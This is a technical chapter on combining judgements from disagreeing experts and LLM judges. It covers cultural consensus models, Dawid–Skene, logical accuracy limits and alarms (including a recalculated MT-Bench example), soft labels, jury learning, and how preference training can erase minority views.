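With two options, rescaling the match rate as in the radiology example gives $D_i D_j$. The theory assumes that the same answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently given that key, and that each person is equally competent on every question.

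Here, the "correct" answer is the one that a group shares. When people in a Guatemalan town say which illnesses are contagious, for example, their shared answer counts as correct even if a doctor would disagree.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students a general knowledge test with 40 true-or-false questions, and estimated each student's competence only from how well the students' answers agreed. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, but were slightly too high on average (0.54 against 0.49). The inferred answer key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. When they used only four of the students, two strong and two weak, the key was right on 37, and all three errors were on questions that had split the four evenly.

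Small panels can be enough if the assumptions hold. With an average competence of 0.7, which means getting 85% of true-or-false questions right, nine people can settle at least 95% of the questions with 99% confidence. With an average competence of 0.5, it takes 23.

Batchelder and Romney later divided 40 of the students into ten panels of four and fitted the model to each panel in two ways. In nine panels the two methods gave almost the same answer key, differing on five answers in total. In the other panel they differed on 9 of the 40 questions, because they gave quite different estimates of which students were competent.

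### The check for a single key

If one key explains all the agreement, the table of rescaled agreement between each pair of people is a multiplication table, with $D_i \times D_j$ in the cell for person $i$ and person $j$. The first factor in a factor analysis is the multiplication table that comes closest to the observed table. The second factor is the best fit to what is left over, and it should be small if there is only one key. Every value on the first factor should also be positive, because the model doesn't allow negative competence.

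Romney and colleagues compared their general knowledge test with two sets of answers from Guatemala about the same 27 illnesses. Informants said whether each illness was contagious and whether it needed a "hot" or a "cold" medicine.

| Questions | People | First factor | Second factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 41 | 13.95 | 2.71 | 5.1 |
| Contagious or not | 24 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 8.6 |
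| Hot or cold medicine | 23 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

The Guatemalan figures are shares of variance and the others are raw sizes, so only their ratios can be compared. The informants clearly shared a set of beliefs about contagion. But on hot and cold medicines, the first factor was hardly larger than the second, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the other 12, in case they formed a separate culture, and still found no single answer key.

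Researchers often require the first factor to be at least three times the size of the second, but that number is a later convention. Romney and colleagues ask for "several times as much variance", and Batchelder and Romney say only that later factors should be small compared with the first. They wanted to give the rule a statistical basis by working out how large the factors would be if the model were true, but made no progress. They describe the check as a "mild" test of fit.

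The check found real problems in two of the ten panels. Both lacked a strong first factor, and one was the panel for which the two methods gave different keys.

### Allowing for several keys

When the check fails, a team can fit a model in which each group of people has its own answer key. The model estimates each group's key and which group each person belongs to.

In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) used a version that doesn't require researchers to fix the number of keys beforehand. Its prior, a Dirichlet process, allows any number of groups, and the data determine how many the model uses. They applied it to a 2021 survey in which 2,105 adults in the United States answered 62 questions about AI, such as how responsible it is to use AI to answer emergency calls.

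The model estimated four keys, for groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. The smallest group was consistently the most positive about AI, and the group of 218 was consistently the most negative. These two groups may therefore differ more in their general attitude to AI than in their views on particular uses of it.

The extension needs several people for each answer key, so a panel like the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies would be too small. A team that found several keys would still have to decide which one its system should follow.

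### Applying the theory to people and language models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used cultural consensus theory to compare language models with people. Their human data came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They chose five countries with low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with higher diversity (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States).

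They asked ten models how someone from a given country would answer 146 of the survey's questions, which covered 12 topics. Each model received six differently worded prompts, which produced 60 sets of answers per country. The models included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Newer systems have since overtaken all of these.

Pothugunta and Lalor inferred one answer key from the people's answers and another from the models' answers, then compared the two. They also compared how much of the variance the first factor explained in each group. A larger share for the models means that they agreed with one another more closely than the people did.

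| Topic | Keys match: less diverse countries | Keys match: more diverse countries | Extra variance explained for models: less diverse | Extra variance explained for models: more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +12 points | +23 points |
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +18 | +17 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +15 | +20 |
| Economic values | 32% | 28% | +8 | +14 |
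| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −31 | −3 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually gave the typical human answer but with less variety. On science and economics, their answers agreed with one another but often differed from the typical human ones. Agreement among these models would have misled a developer who took it as a sign that they were right. On well-being, the models agreed less than people did, especially in the less diverse countries. This was the only difference between the more and less diverse countries that remained statistically significant after correction for testing 12 topics.

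In a separate analysis, Pothugunta and Lalor pooled people and models and gave each a competence score. Some models outscored the average person on some topics. The researchers warn against reading this as superior cultural knowledge, because the score measures closeness to the majority pattern. A model that always gave the most common answer would outscore most people.

The extra agreement is hard to interpret. People answered for themselves, while the models had to predict what someone from the country would say, and predictions of a typical answer vary less than people's own answers. The 60 sets of answers also weren't independent, since each model supplied six of them and half of the models were versions of Qwen. Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed each prompt separately and found that the topic mattered more than the wording, but this doesn't remove the overlap between related models.

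The theory may also not suit the survey. Romney and colleagues designed it for shared beliefs and said that preferences would need other models. The well-being questions cover how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or a safe home in the past year. Honest answers depend on each family's circumstances, so an unusual answer doesn't make a respondent less competent. The study also reports the variance explained by the first factor but not its ratio to the second factor's, so readers can't check for each topic whether respondents shared a single answer key.

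### When the majority shares an error

The key estimated from the 41 students' answers got only one question wrong, which was whether the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most students wrongly thought he was. Romney and colleagues called the model's probabilities for the test uninteresting because they were so close to 0 or 1, so the probabilities gave little indication of the mistake. They wrote that "we can never guard against such errors completely."

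A single shared mistake does little harm to the accuracy estimates, but a systematic one can reverse them. Suppose five radiologists read 100 scans, 50 of which show cancer. Twenty of the cancers are a rare kind that three of the radiologists read as scar tissue, because the same textbook taught them to. The other two trained elsewhere and recognise it. Nobody makes any other mistakes, so the three are right on 80% of the scans and the other two on all of them.

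The Dawid–Skene model uses only the five people's answers. Three of them always agree, and the other two say "cancer" on 20 more scans than the three do. Under the independence assumption, the most probable explanation is that the three are never wrong and the two raise false alarms. The model therefore rates the three as 100% accurate and the two as 80% accurate, when the reverse is true, and it labels all 20 rare cancers "harmless" with complete confidence.

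This differs from the earlier example, in which one strong radiologist outvoted two weak ones. The weak radiologists' errors were independent, so they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is very sensitive to people who "know" wrong answers. They think this is probably a good feature, because a culture in which everybody held a private view wouldn't be coherent. That is reasonable for an anthropologist studying what a community believes, but it doesn't help a hospital determine who has cancer.

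A majority school of thought has the same effect, and the check for a single key can miss it. Suppose 20 psychiatrists pass or fail 100 chatbot replies. Fourteen share one standard, six share another, and each applies their own standard perfectly. The two schools agree on 80 replies and give opposite grades on the other 20. The rescaled agreement is then 1 within each school and 0.6 between them. The first factor is 16.8 and the second is 3.2, a ratio of more than five to one, and every value on the first factor is positive, so the panel passes the check despite using two standards.

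These results would easily pass the three-to-one rule. The model would then estimate a competence of about 0.98 for the fourteen and 0.76 for the six, and adopt the fourteen's grade on every disputed reply. The six would appear to be worse psychiatrists, although they only have a different standard. A team can detect this by checking each psychiatrist's value on the second factor as well as the ratio. In this example, those values have one sign for the fourteen and the opposite sign for the six.

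### Checking the key against outcomes

When later evidence such as a biopsy shows which answers were correct, a team should set some of those cases aside and use them to check the inferred answer key, concentrating on the items that divided the experts. It should also compare each expert's estimated accuracy with their actual record. In the textbook example, biopsies on a few of the 20 disputed scans would have been enough to show that the two dissenters were right.

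Known outcomes can also be used in the model itself. For those cases, the E-step sets the probability of the confirmed answer to 1 instead of estimating it, so the error tables are based partly on known outcomes and not only on agreement among experts.

Hospitals usually biopsy only the shadows that somebody found suspicious. If all five radiologists mistake a tumour for scar tissue, the patient may never have a biopsy, and the shared error won't show up in the comparison. The team therefore needs to follow up a random sample of patients whom everyone cleared, perhaps by checking their records a year or two later.

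Other questions, such as how much risk a chatbot should accept to keep a distressed user's trust, have no such outcome. On these questions, a hidden-answer model can still describe the most widely shared standard. Its competence scores then measure how closely people conform to that standard, so a team has no grounds for using them to discount the people who reject it.

The hardest cases are those where a correct answer exists but nobody can obtain it, such as old scans of patients the hospital can no longer trace. A team then has to rely on the independence assumption or use methods that need no probability model but only identify the combinations of accuracies that are logically possible.

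## Proving limits on how accurate disagreeing experts can be

When two radiologists disagree about an old scan, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) builds a method on this fact in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. The method assumes that a correct answer key exists and works out how accurate the experts could be, given their answers. A hidden-answer model such as Dawid and Skene's produces one best estimate, but it has to assume something about how the experts make mistakes. Corrada-Emmanuel's method makes no such assumption, so it only rules out some levels of accuracy and leaves the rest possible.

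### The simplest limit

Suppose two experts give different answers on a share $d$ of the questions. At least one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their error rates add up to at least $d$. The one who makes more mistakes must then have an error rate of at least $d/2$:

$$\text{accuracy of the less accurate expert} \le 1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

At 80% agreement, $d$ is 0.2 and the ceiling is 90%. The same ceiling applies to the two experts' average accuracy. Both experts reach it if they are right whenever they agree and each is right on half of the disputed questions.

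The rate at which experts agree does not set a useful lower limit on their accuracy. Two experts who agree on 80% of the questions may be wrong on all of those. If the questions are yes/no, one expert must be right each time they differ, so their average accuracy is at least 10%, but one of them could still get every question wrong. With three possible answers, both could get every question wrong.

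The argument extends to larger panels, because whichever answer is counted as correct, the number of experts who are right can't exceed the number who gave the most common answer. When ten clinicians split eight to two, their average accuracy on that question is at most 80%.

### From answer totals to possible scores

High overall accuracy can hide a serious failure. If 5% of scans show cancer, a radiologist who labels every scan cancer-free is right 95% of the time but misses every cancer. The full method therefore counts correct answers separately for each label.

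Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, set this out for tests with two labels, $a$ and $b$. They describe an expert's performance with three numbers: $Q_a$, the number of items whose correct answer is $a$, and $R_{a,a}$ and $R_{b,b}$, the numbers of $a$ items and $b$ items that the expert got right. On a test of $Q$ items, the number of possible combinations is

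$$\frac{(Q+1)(Q+2)(Q+3)}{6}$$

which comes to 286 for a test of 10 items.

Now suppose the expert answered "a" four times and "b" six times. Some of her "a" answers were correct, and the others were $b$ items that she got wrong. With $Q_b = 10 - Q_a$, this means

$$4 = R_{a,a} + (Q_b - R_{b,b})$$

Only 35 of the 286 combinations satisfy the equation. Zero to four of her "a" answers could be correct, which gives five possibilities, and zero to six of her "b" answers could be correct, which gives seven. Those two numbers determine the rest of the combination, so there are 5 × 7 = 35 combinations.

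The reduction is larger on longer tests. In one of the paper's examples, three language models graded a fourth model's work on 281 arithmetic problems. Each grader has about 3.8 million possible combinations before anyone looks at the grades, and at most about 20,000 once the totals are known.

The 35 combinations still include every overall score from 0 to 10, so we can't tell how well an expert did from how many times she gave each answer. But these counts limit her possible scores under any particular answer key. If seven of the ten items are really $a$, she must have got at least three of them wrong, because she answered $a$ only four times. A second expert has to be marked against the same key, and the two sets of limits may conflict.

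### An alarm that works without a key

To turn this into a test, the user chooses a minimum standard, such as more than 50% correct on each label. A program then checks, for each possible key count, whether every expert could meet the standard. If no count would allow all of them to meet it, at least one expert has failed. *The Algebra and Geometry of the Axioms of Unsupervised Evaluation*, part of the documentation for Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software, explains that this works because any answer key, known or unknown, must have one of those counts, so whatever holds for all the counts holds for the real key.

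NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers* gives an example in which two experts label the same ten items. One answers "a" twice and "b" eight times, while the other answers "a" eight times and "b" twice. The first expert can get more than half of the $a$ items right only if there are three or fewer $a$ items, and the second can get more than half of the $b$ items right only if there are three or fewer $b$ items. That accounts for at most six of the ten items, so the alarm sounds. If the second expert had answered "a" three times and "b" seven times, the alarm would not sound, because both experts could get more than half of each type right if there were two $a$ items and eight $b$ items.

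The same reasoning gives a shortcut that needs no program. Let $m_\ell$ be the smallest number of times that any expert gave label $\ell$. If every expert is to get at least a share $x$ of each label's items right, the key can contain at most $m_\ell/x$ items with that label. The counts for all labels must add up to $Q$, so

$$x \le \frac{\sum_\ell m_\ell}{Q}$$

In the first example this is (2 + 2)/10, or 40%. The true maximum is sometimes slightly lower, because a key can't contain a fraction of an item.

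An alarm that uses only totals misses some obvious disagreements. Suppose two judges each answer "a" ten times and "tie" ten times, but one says "a" exactly where the other says "tie". Their totals are identical, so the alarm does not go off, although they never agree. Corrada-Emmanuel handles such cases with further equations that compare the answers item by item. The simple limit also works here, because $d$ is 1, which means at least one judge is right no more than half the time.

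### The MT-Bench example

Corrada-Emmanuel's main worked example comes from MT-Bench, the chatbot test in which judges picked the better of two answers or called a tie. He wanted comparisons with at least two human expert votes, a grade from GPT-4 and a grade from the MT-Bench team. Of 269 comparisons with enough expert votes, 25 also had both grades.

| Grader | Said "a" | Said "b" | Said "tie" |
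|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench team | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

(The September 2025 paper attributes these totals the other way round in one passage. The list of items in a follow-up paper supports the version above, and the calculation is the same either way.)

Both graders do badly on at least one label when scored against a key made from the human expert votes, a key with 4 $a$ items, 14 $b$ items and 7 ties. The team got one of the four $a$ items right, and GPT-4 got one of the seven ties right. Corrada-Emmanuel then sets the expert votes aside and asks what can be proved from the totals alone. In his September paper, he concludes that no possible key would make both graders more than 50% correct on every label. The follow-up, published in October 2025, lowers the figure to 46%.

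Both claims are wrong. The following check appears in neither paper, and it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the key contains 6 $a$ items, 15 $b$ items and 4 ties. The MT-Bench team could then have done this well:

| Correct answer | Team said "a" | Team said "b" | Team said "tie" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (6 items) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 83% |
| b (15 items) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
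| tie (4 items) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 10 | |

Under the same key, GPT-4 could have done this well:

| Correct answer | GPT-4 said "a" | GPT-4 said "b" | GPT-4 said "tie" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (6 items) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| b (15 items) | 0 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| tie (4 items) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Total | 4 | 18 | 3 | |

The totals match the answers that the graders gave, and both graders are at least two-thirds correct on every label.

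Two-thirds is also the highest level that both can reach. GPT-4 said "a" only four times, so it can get two-thirds of the $a$ items right only if there are at most 6. The team said "b" ten times, which allows at most 15 $b$ items, and GPT-4's three "tie" answers allow at most 4 ties. These limits add up to exactly 25, the number of items on the test, so the key must contain 6 $a$ items, 15 $b$ items and 4 ties. Any higher standard would lower the limits to at most 5, 14 and 4, which cover only 23 items.

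These totals should therefore trigger an alarm set above two-thirds but not one set at 50%. Of the 351 possible key counts, 25 include every label and let both graders exceed 50% on all three.

Comparing the answers item by item doesn't rescue the claim. The September paper lists how often each pair of answers occurred, and the key with 6, 15 and 4 items fits that list too:

| Team's answer | GPT-4's answer | Comparisons | Answer in the key |
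|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | a |
| a | b | 2 | a |
| tie | a | 1 | a |
| b | b | 10 | b |
| tie | b | 6 | b for five, tie for one |
| tie | tie | 3 | tie |

The item list printed in the October paper also gives slightly different totals for GPT-4's answers, 5, 18 and 2 instead of 4, 18 and 3. The maximum with the printed totals is still two-thirds, reached under a key with 7, 15 and 3 items. Matching the printed answers item by item lowers the maximum to 62.5%, still well above both published figures.

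The error seems to be in the worked example, not the method. NTQR includes a three-label test of ten items on which one expert gives the labels 5, 3 and 2 times and another gives them 2, 3 and 5 times. The software and the arithmetic used above find the same three answer-key counts under which both experts can exceed 50% on every label. NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, the overview page for the software, announces a rebuilt version of the alarms but no correction to the MT-Bench example.

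The published conclusion is true when the human votes are used as the answer key, since each grader scored below 50% on at least one label. But the totals alone don't prove it. They would prove it if the user also knew that the key contained at least six ties, because GPT-4's three "tie" answers could then match at most half of them. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues suggest using such outside knowledge where it exists. For example, a hospital may know roughly what share of its scans show cancer, and could limit the alarm to answer keys with a share in that range.

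### What the alarm cannot detect

An alarm based on disagreement cannot detect errors when experts agree. If every radiologist mistakes the same tumour for scar tissue, their answers are still consistent with all of them having a perfect score, so the alarm stays silent at any setting. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare the alarm to a smoke detector, which can show that something may be on fire but not what caused the fire or how to put it out. They advise using enough experts that a few failures are more likely than all of them failing together, but this helps only if the experts tend to fail separately.

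When some experts dissent, the logical method handles shared errors better than the Dawid–Skene model does. In the textbook example, three of the five radiologists misread the same 20 of 100 scans, and the other two read every scan correctly. The Dawid–Skene model rated the three as perfect and the two dissenters as 80% accurate. The logical method allows both that possibility and the true one, so it proves only that the five average at most 92% accuracy. Their true average is 88%. This result wouldn't tell a hospital which radiologists to believe, but it wouldn't mislead the hospital either.

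The alarm also doesn't identify who fails the standard, because that depends on the answer key, which nobody has. In the MT-Bench example, if the key had 8 $a$ items, 9 $b$ items and 8 ties, GPT-4 would fail the 50% standard and the team could pass it. If the key had 3 $a$ items, 20 $b$ items and 2 ties, the team would fail and GPT-4 could pass.

The answer key may also be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that a user can treat a proposed answer key as one more set of answers and include it when running the alarm. If two LLM judges pass together but the alarm sounds when the key is added, then either the key or at least one of the judges falls short of the standard. This is an easy way to find keys that should be rechecked, though people who know the subject still have to check them.

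A user who wants a more precise result has to assume more. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) shows in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* that if three judges answer yes/no questions and make their errors independently, only two evaluations fit their answers. As in the hidden-answer models, the two are the reverse of each other, so somebody still has to decide which is right.

That precision is lost if the independence assumption is false. In one test with three classifiers in *The logic of NTQR evaluations*, the correct answer was $a$ for 40% of the items. The method that assumes independence estimated 21%, while majority voting estimated about 45%. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) reports that the same method still estimated the classifiers' accuracy better than majority voting did. The paper also uses the estimated correlations between errors as a sign that the evaluation may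 have failed.

### Whether studies should report the limit

In his October paper, Corrada-Emmanuel proposes a minimum standard for studies that build an answer key from the judgements of disagreeing experts. Each study should report how accurate the experts could be, given their disagreements, by stating that the key is consistent with all of them being at least a certain percentage correct on every label. Readers who see only "80% agreement" have to guess what it implies about the experts, and the new figure would remove some of that guesswork.

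The simplest limit already gives such a figure for several of the datasets discussed earlier. These are ceilings on the average accuracy of the people who gave the answers, assuming that each item has one correct answer:

| Judgements | How often judges differed | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first questions, ties left out | 19% | 90.5% |
| MT-Bench, first questions, ties counted | 37% | 81.5% |
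| Physicians in HealthBench | 22.5% | about 89% |
| Sleep stages, panels of three | 44% | about 85% |
| Comments, toxic or not | 36% | 82% |

(For the sleep recordings, at least one technologist in three is wrong on each disputed stretch, so the minimum error rate is a third of 44%.)

The best argument for the proposal is that these limits are hard to dispute, because they don't depend on the experts making independent errors, on most experts being better than chance, or on any statistical model. A company that claims its graders are 95% accurate can't also report that two of them disagree on 20% of items, unless it explains why some items have no correct answer. Anyone with the counts can check this. In the MT-Bench example, the published totals were enough to find the mistake. A rule that required the limit would push more studies to publish their counts.

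However, the wording of the proposed statement is easy to misread. "Consistent with being at least 67% correct" sounds like a guarantee that the experts are at least 67% correct, when they could all be far less accurate. For the MT-Bench example, a safer statement would be that at least one grader is no more than two-thirds correct on at least one label, which conveys the same finding without seeming to guarantee a minimum accuracy.

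The ceiling can also rise without the experts getting better. Experts who confer before they answer, or who all come from one department, will disagree less, which raises the ceiling even if they share more mistakes. A panel that always agrees could have a ceiling of 100% and still be wrong about half the items.

The simple limit is calculated from the agreement rate alone, so it also misses whatever the agreement rate misses. The mostly good and evenly mixed batches of chatbot outputs both have a ceiling of 90%, although their kappas were far apart. Even with the full counts and a requirement of equal accuracy on each label, the ceiling is still just under 90% for the first batch and exactly 90% for the second. The batch in which the experts never agreed on a failure has the highest ceiling of the three, at 95%.

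Corrada-Emmanuel also suggests that the figure could stand in for the error in the answer key. That doesn't follow. A majority vote can be more accurate than the people who cast it, and experts who share a blind spot can produce a key that is wrong wherever the best of them dissented.

A proposal in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) would cover some of this gap. The paper argues that studies using LLM judges should report results for separate parts of the dataset, tests for bias, a record of the procedure, and an estimate of how far the judges' errors depend on one another. This last estimate is harder to supply than Corrada-Emmanuel's limit, since a team usually needs some trusted answers to make it. But it complements the limit, which shows how good the judges could be at best, by helping readers decide how much weight to give the items on which the judges agreed.

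Neither figure makes sense if the questions have no correct answer. Psychiatrists A and C gave different marks for boundaries and disclaimers on at least 163 of 360 chatbot replies, or 45%. Under the formula, at least one of them is right no more than 77% of the time. But if their different standards are both legitimate, these disagreements needn't be mistakes by either psychiatrist. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that a test may have no answer key, and that a user can't work out by logic when this is so. The team has to settle whether the questions have correct answers before it reports any limit.

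## Modelling the range of expert judgements

Suppose a hospital's psychiatrists judge the same chatbot replies twice, with full details of the user, and still disagree about whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI. The hospital considers both standards legitimate. It needs a model that predicts how its experts would split over a new reply, as well as which view most of them would hold.

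In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty criticised seven "myths" about labelling data, among them that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) developed this criticism into a position called perspectivism. In its weak form, a team collects many judgements of each item but may reduce them to one label. In its strong form, the team keeps them all throughout training and testing.

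Cabitza and colleagues apply the idea to medicine as well as to language. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists read 427 images, and none matched the majority more than 89% of the time. The majority labels therefore didn't fully represent any of the radiologists, although some of the minority readings may have been wrong.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and finds that researchers increasingly try to predict the whole distribution of labels. The survey counts hidden-answer models such as Dawid and Skene's, which assume one true label, as an early stage of this work.

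### Training on the share who give each answer

If seven of ten psychiatrists pass a reply, a team that uses majority votes records "pass" and trains its model exactly as if all ten had agreed. A soft label records the share instead, here $s = 0.7$. The model outputs a probability $p$ of "pass", and training adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\,s\ln p \;-\; (1-s)\ln(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest when $p$ equals $s$. If $s = 0.7$, the loss is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$ and 1.39 at $p = 0.99$, so it penalises the model for being more confident than the split among experts justifies.

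The simplest version needs no new software. The team can copy each item once for every judgement it received, so the reply appears seven times labelled "pass" and three times labelled "fail". The total loss over the ten copies is ten times the loss above, so training moves the model towards the same 70%.

Soft labels don't record who disagreed. Suppose the psychiatrists split six to four in favour of each of two replies. Both replies get a label of 0.6, even if the same four people objected both times, which may mean that they share a different standard.

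### A separate output for each expert

To keep that information, a team can train a model to predict each expert's own answer. The usual design has one shared network that reads the reply and a small separate output for each expert. If $y_{ij}$ is expert $j$'s judgement of item $i$, and $p_j(x_i)$ is the model's prediction of it, training minimises the total loss over all the judgements that the experts actually gave:

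$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\bigl(y_{ij},\, p_j(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of experts who judged item $i$. Psychiatrist A's judgements adjust the shared network and A's output, but not C's. To predict how the panel would divide over a new reply, the team counts the "pass" outputs.

Each expert has to judge enough items to train their own output, which is impractical with thousands of annotators who each label a few. Many newer systems therefore describe each annotator by a short list of numbers, learned from that person's labels, and feed it into one model along with the item. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a similar way to reduce the data needed from each person in preference training, called low-rank reward modelling. The system learns a few reward functions that everyone shares, and represents each person by the weight they put on each function. One function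 might favour warm replies and another replies that refer the user to a doctor, although the learned functions needn't have such clear meanings.

### Choosing a jury

Predicting every expert's answer still leaves open whose answers should count. In jury learning, the designer makes that choice openly. Gordon and colleagues built a system for judging whether online comments are toxic, which works as follows:

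1. A model learns to predict each annotator's rating of a comment from the text, the annotator's own past ratings and the groups to which the annotator belongs.
2. The designer describes a jury, for example twelve seats with six for women and six for men.
3. The program fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment, and takes the average or the majority vote.
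4. It repeats this with many juries that fit the same description, and reports the verdict of the median jury.

How a designer divides a jury's seats between schools of psychiatry can decide its verdict. Suppose 70% of the psychiatrists from one school would call a reply unsafe, but only 30% of those from another. A jury with nine seats for the first school and three for the second will on average cast $9(0.7) + 3(0.3) = 7.2$ of its twelve votes for "unsafe". If the designer swaps the two allocations, the average falls to 4.8 and the typical verdict becomes "safe".

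Gordon and colleagues trained the system on ratings from 17,280 annotators, who each rated at least 20 comments. Its predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that doesn't distinguish between people. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the juries changed 14% of the system's classifications. There is no independent standard for judging whether the changed classifications were better, but they represent people the moderators deliberately chose, and the designer can see each juror's predicted vote.

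A designer can only choose groups recorded in the dataset, and the software rejects any group with too few annotators to fill the repeated juries. Taking the median protects the verdict against wrong predictions about a few jurors, but not against a mistake that affects most of them.

### How well the methods predict a division

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) compares majority labels, soft labels and separate outputs on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of them.

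The three methods predicted the majority about equally well. Averaged over two language models and the three dialects, each scored about 0.75 out of 1 on Macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight. The predicted share of annotators who would call a comment sexist was off by an average of 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate outputs. Most of the individual differences behind these averages could have been due to chance.

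Soft labels mainly made the predictions less extreme. They brought the predicted shares closer to the annotators' on the disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on the unanimous comments in six. None of the models could reliably tell which comments people would dispute. Given one disputed and one unanimous comment, the best model identified the disputed one 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for a simple method based on word frequencies. Borgohain and Mariathas had a similar difficulty with HealthBench, where their best model scored 58%.

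With three annotators, the recorded share who chose a given label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it is a rough target. A larger panel might have tested soft labels better.

### Whether a model can learn one expert's standard

Separate outputs and juries both depend on predicting individuals' judgements. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model score business proposals as each of nine experts would. Three were language technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. The experts had scored AI-generated proposals, based on patents, on six qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness.

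Lin and colleagues tried four methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The first three were asking the model for a score with no examples, including a few of the expert's scores in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on a small set of the expert's scores. The fourth, model editing, makes a targeted change to the model's weights. In the version shown here, model editing used information about the expert's background. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

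| Business expert | No examples | A few examples | Fine-tuning | Editing with background | Change after adding stated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | +2.0 points |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% | −2.9 |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% | −2.3 |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 0 |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | −0.8 |
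| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% | −3.3 |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% | −4.3 |

No method worked best for every expert, and even the best result matched fewer than half of an expert's scores. Compared with using background alone, adding the criteria the experts said they used lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. When their reasoning about example proposals was added as well, accuracy was still lower than with background alone for seven.

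Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so their stated criteria may have been explanations they thought of later. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is thin. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of roughly 40 to 150 scores per expert, and at that size six of the seven drops amount to between one and three scores. Lin and colleagues tested the criteria only through editing, a technique designed mainly for changing facts. Llama-3.1-8B is also a small model from 2024, and a larger model given the criteria in its prompt might have used them better.

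Exact matching is also a strict test. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, and all the other scores moved by one point. These percentages are consistent with a sample as small as eight. If scores within one point counted as a match, the experts would have agreed with themselves every time, while the edited model would have matched them 58.5% of the time and the original model 45.7%. Expert inconsistency alone therefore does not explain most of the remaining gap.

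During editing, the model's average accuracy was 36% for technical validity but 4% for innovativeness. An accuracy of 4% is worse than random guessing on any ordinary rating scale, so the model probably used the scale differently from the experts. A simple adjustment to its scores might have corrected part of this difference.

### What preference training does to a split

Most chatbots learn from comparisons between replies. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists prefer reply A, which urges a user to ring for help, and 40% prefer reply B, which keeps the conversation going. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that fits their choices is

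$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

So far, the reward model has kept the division, though only as a smaller gap than a more united panel would produce. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of reply $y$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible result is

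$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The ratio of A to B is therefore the starting ratio multiplied by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 1.5 when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, and $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, when it is 0.1.

| How often the chatbot gave A at the start | After training, weight 1 | After training, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

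The trained chatbot reproduces the psychiatrists' division only with certain combinations of starting behaviour and penalty weight. It does so, for example, if it starts out equally likely to give either reply and the weight is 1. If the weight is 0.1 instead, it gives the reply preferred by a 60% majority almost every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) derives the formula for a weight of 1 and uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the starting model favours one reply so strongly that the minority's choice disappears.

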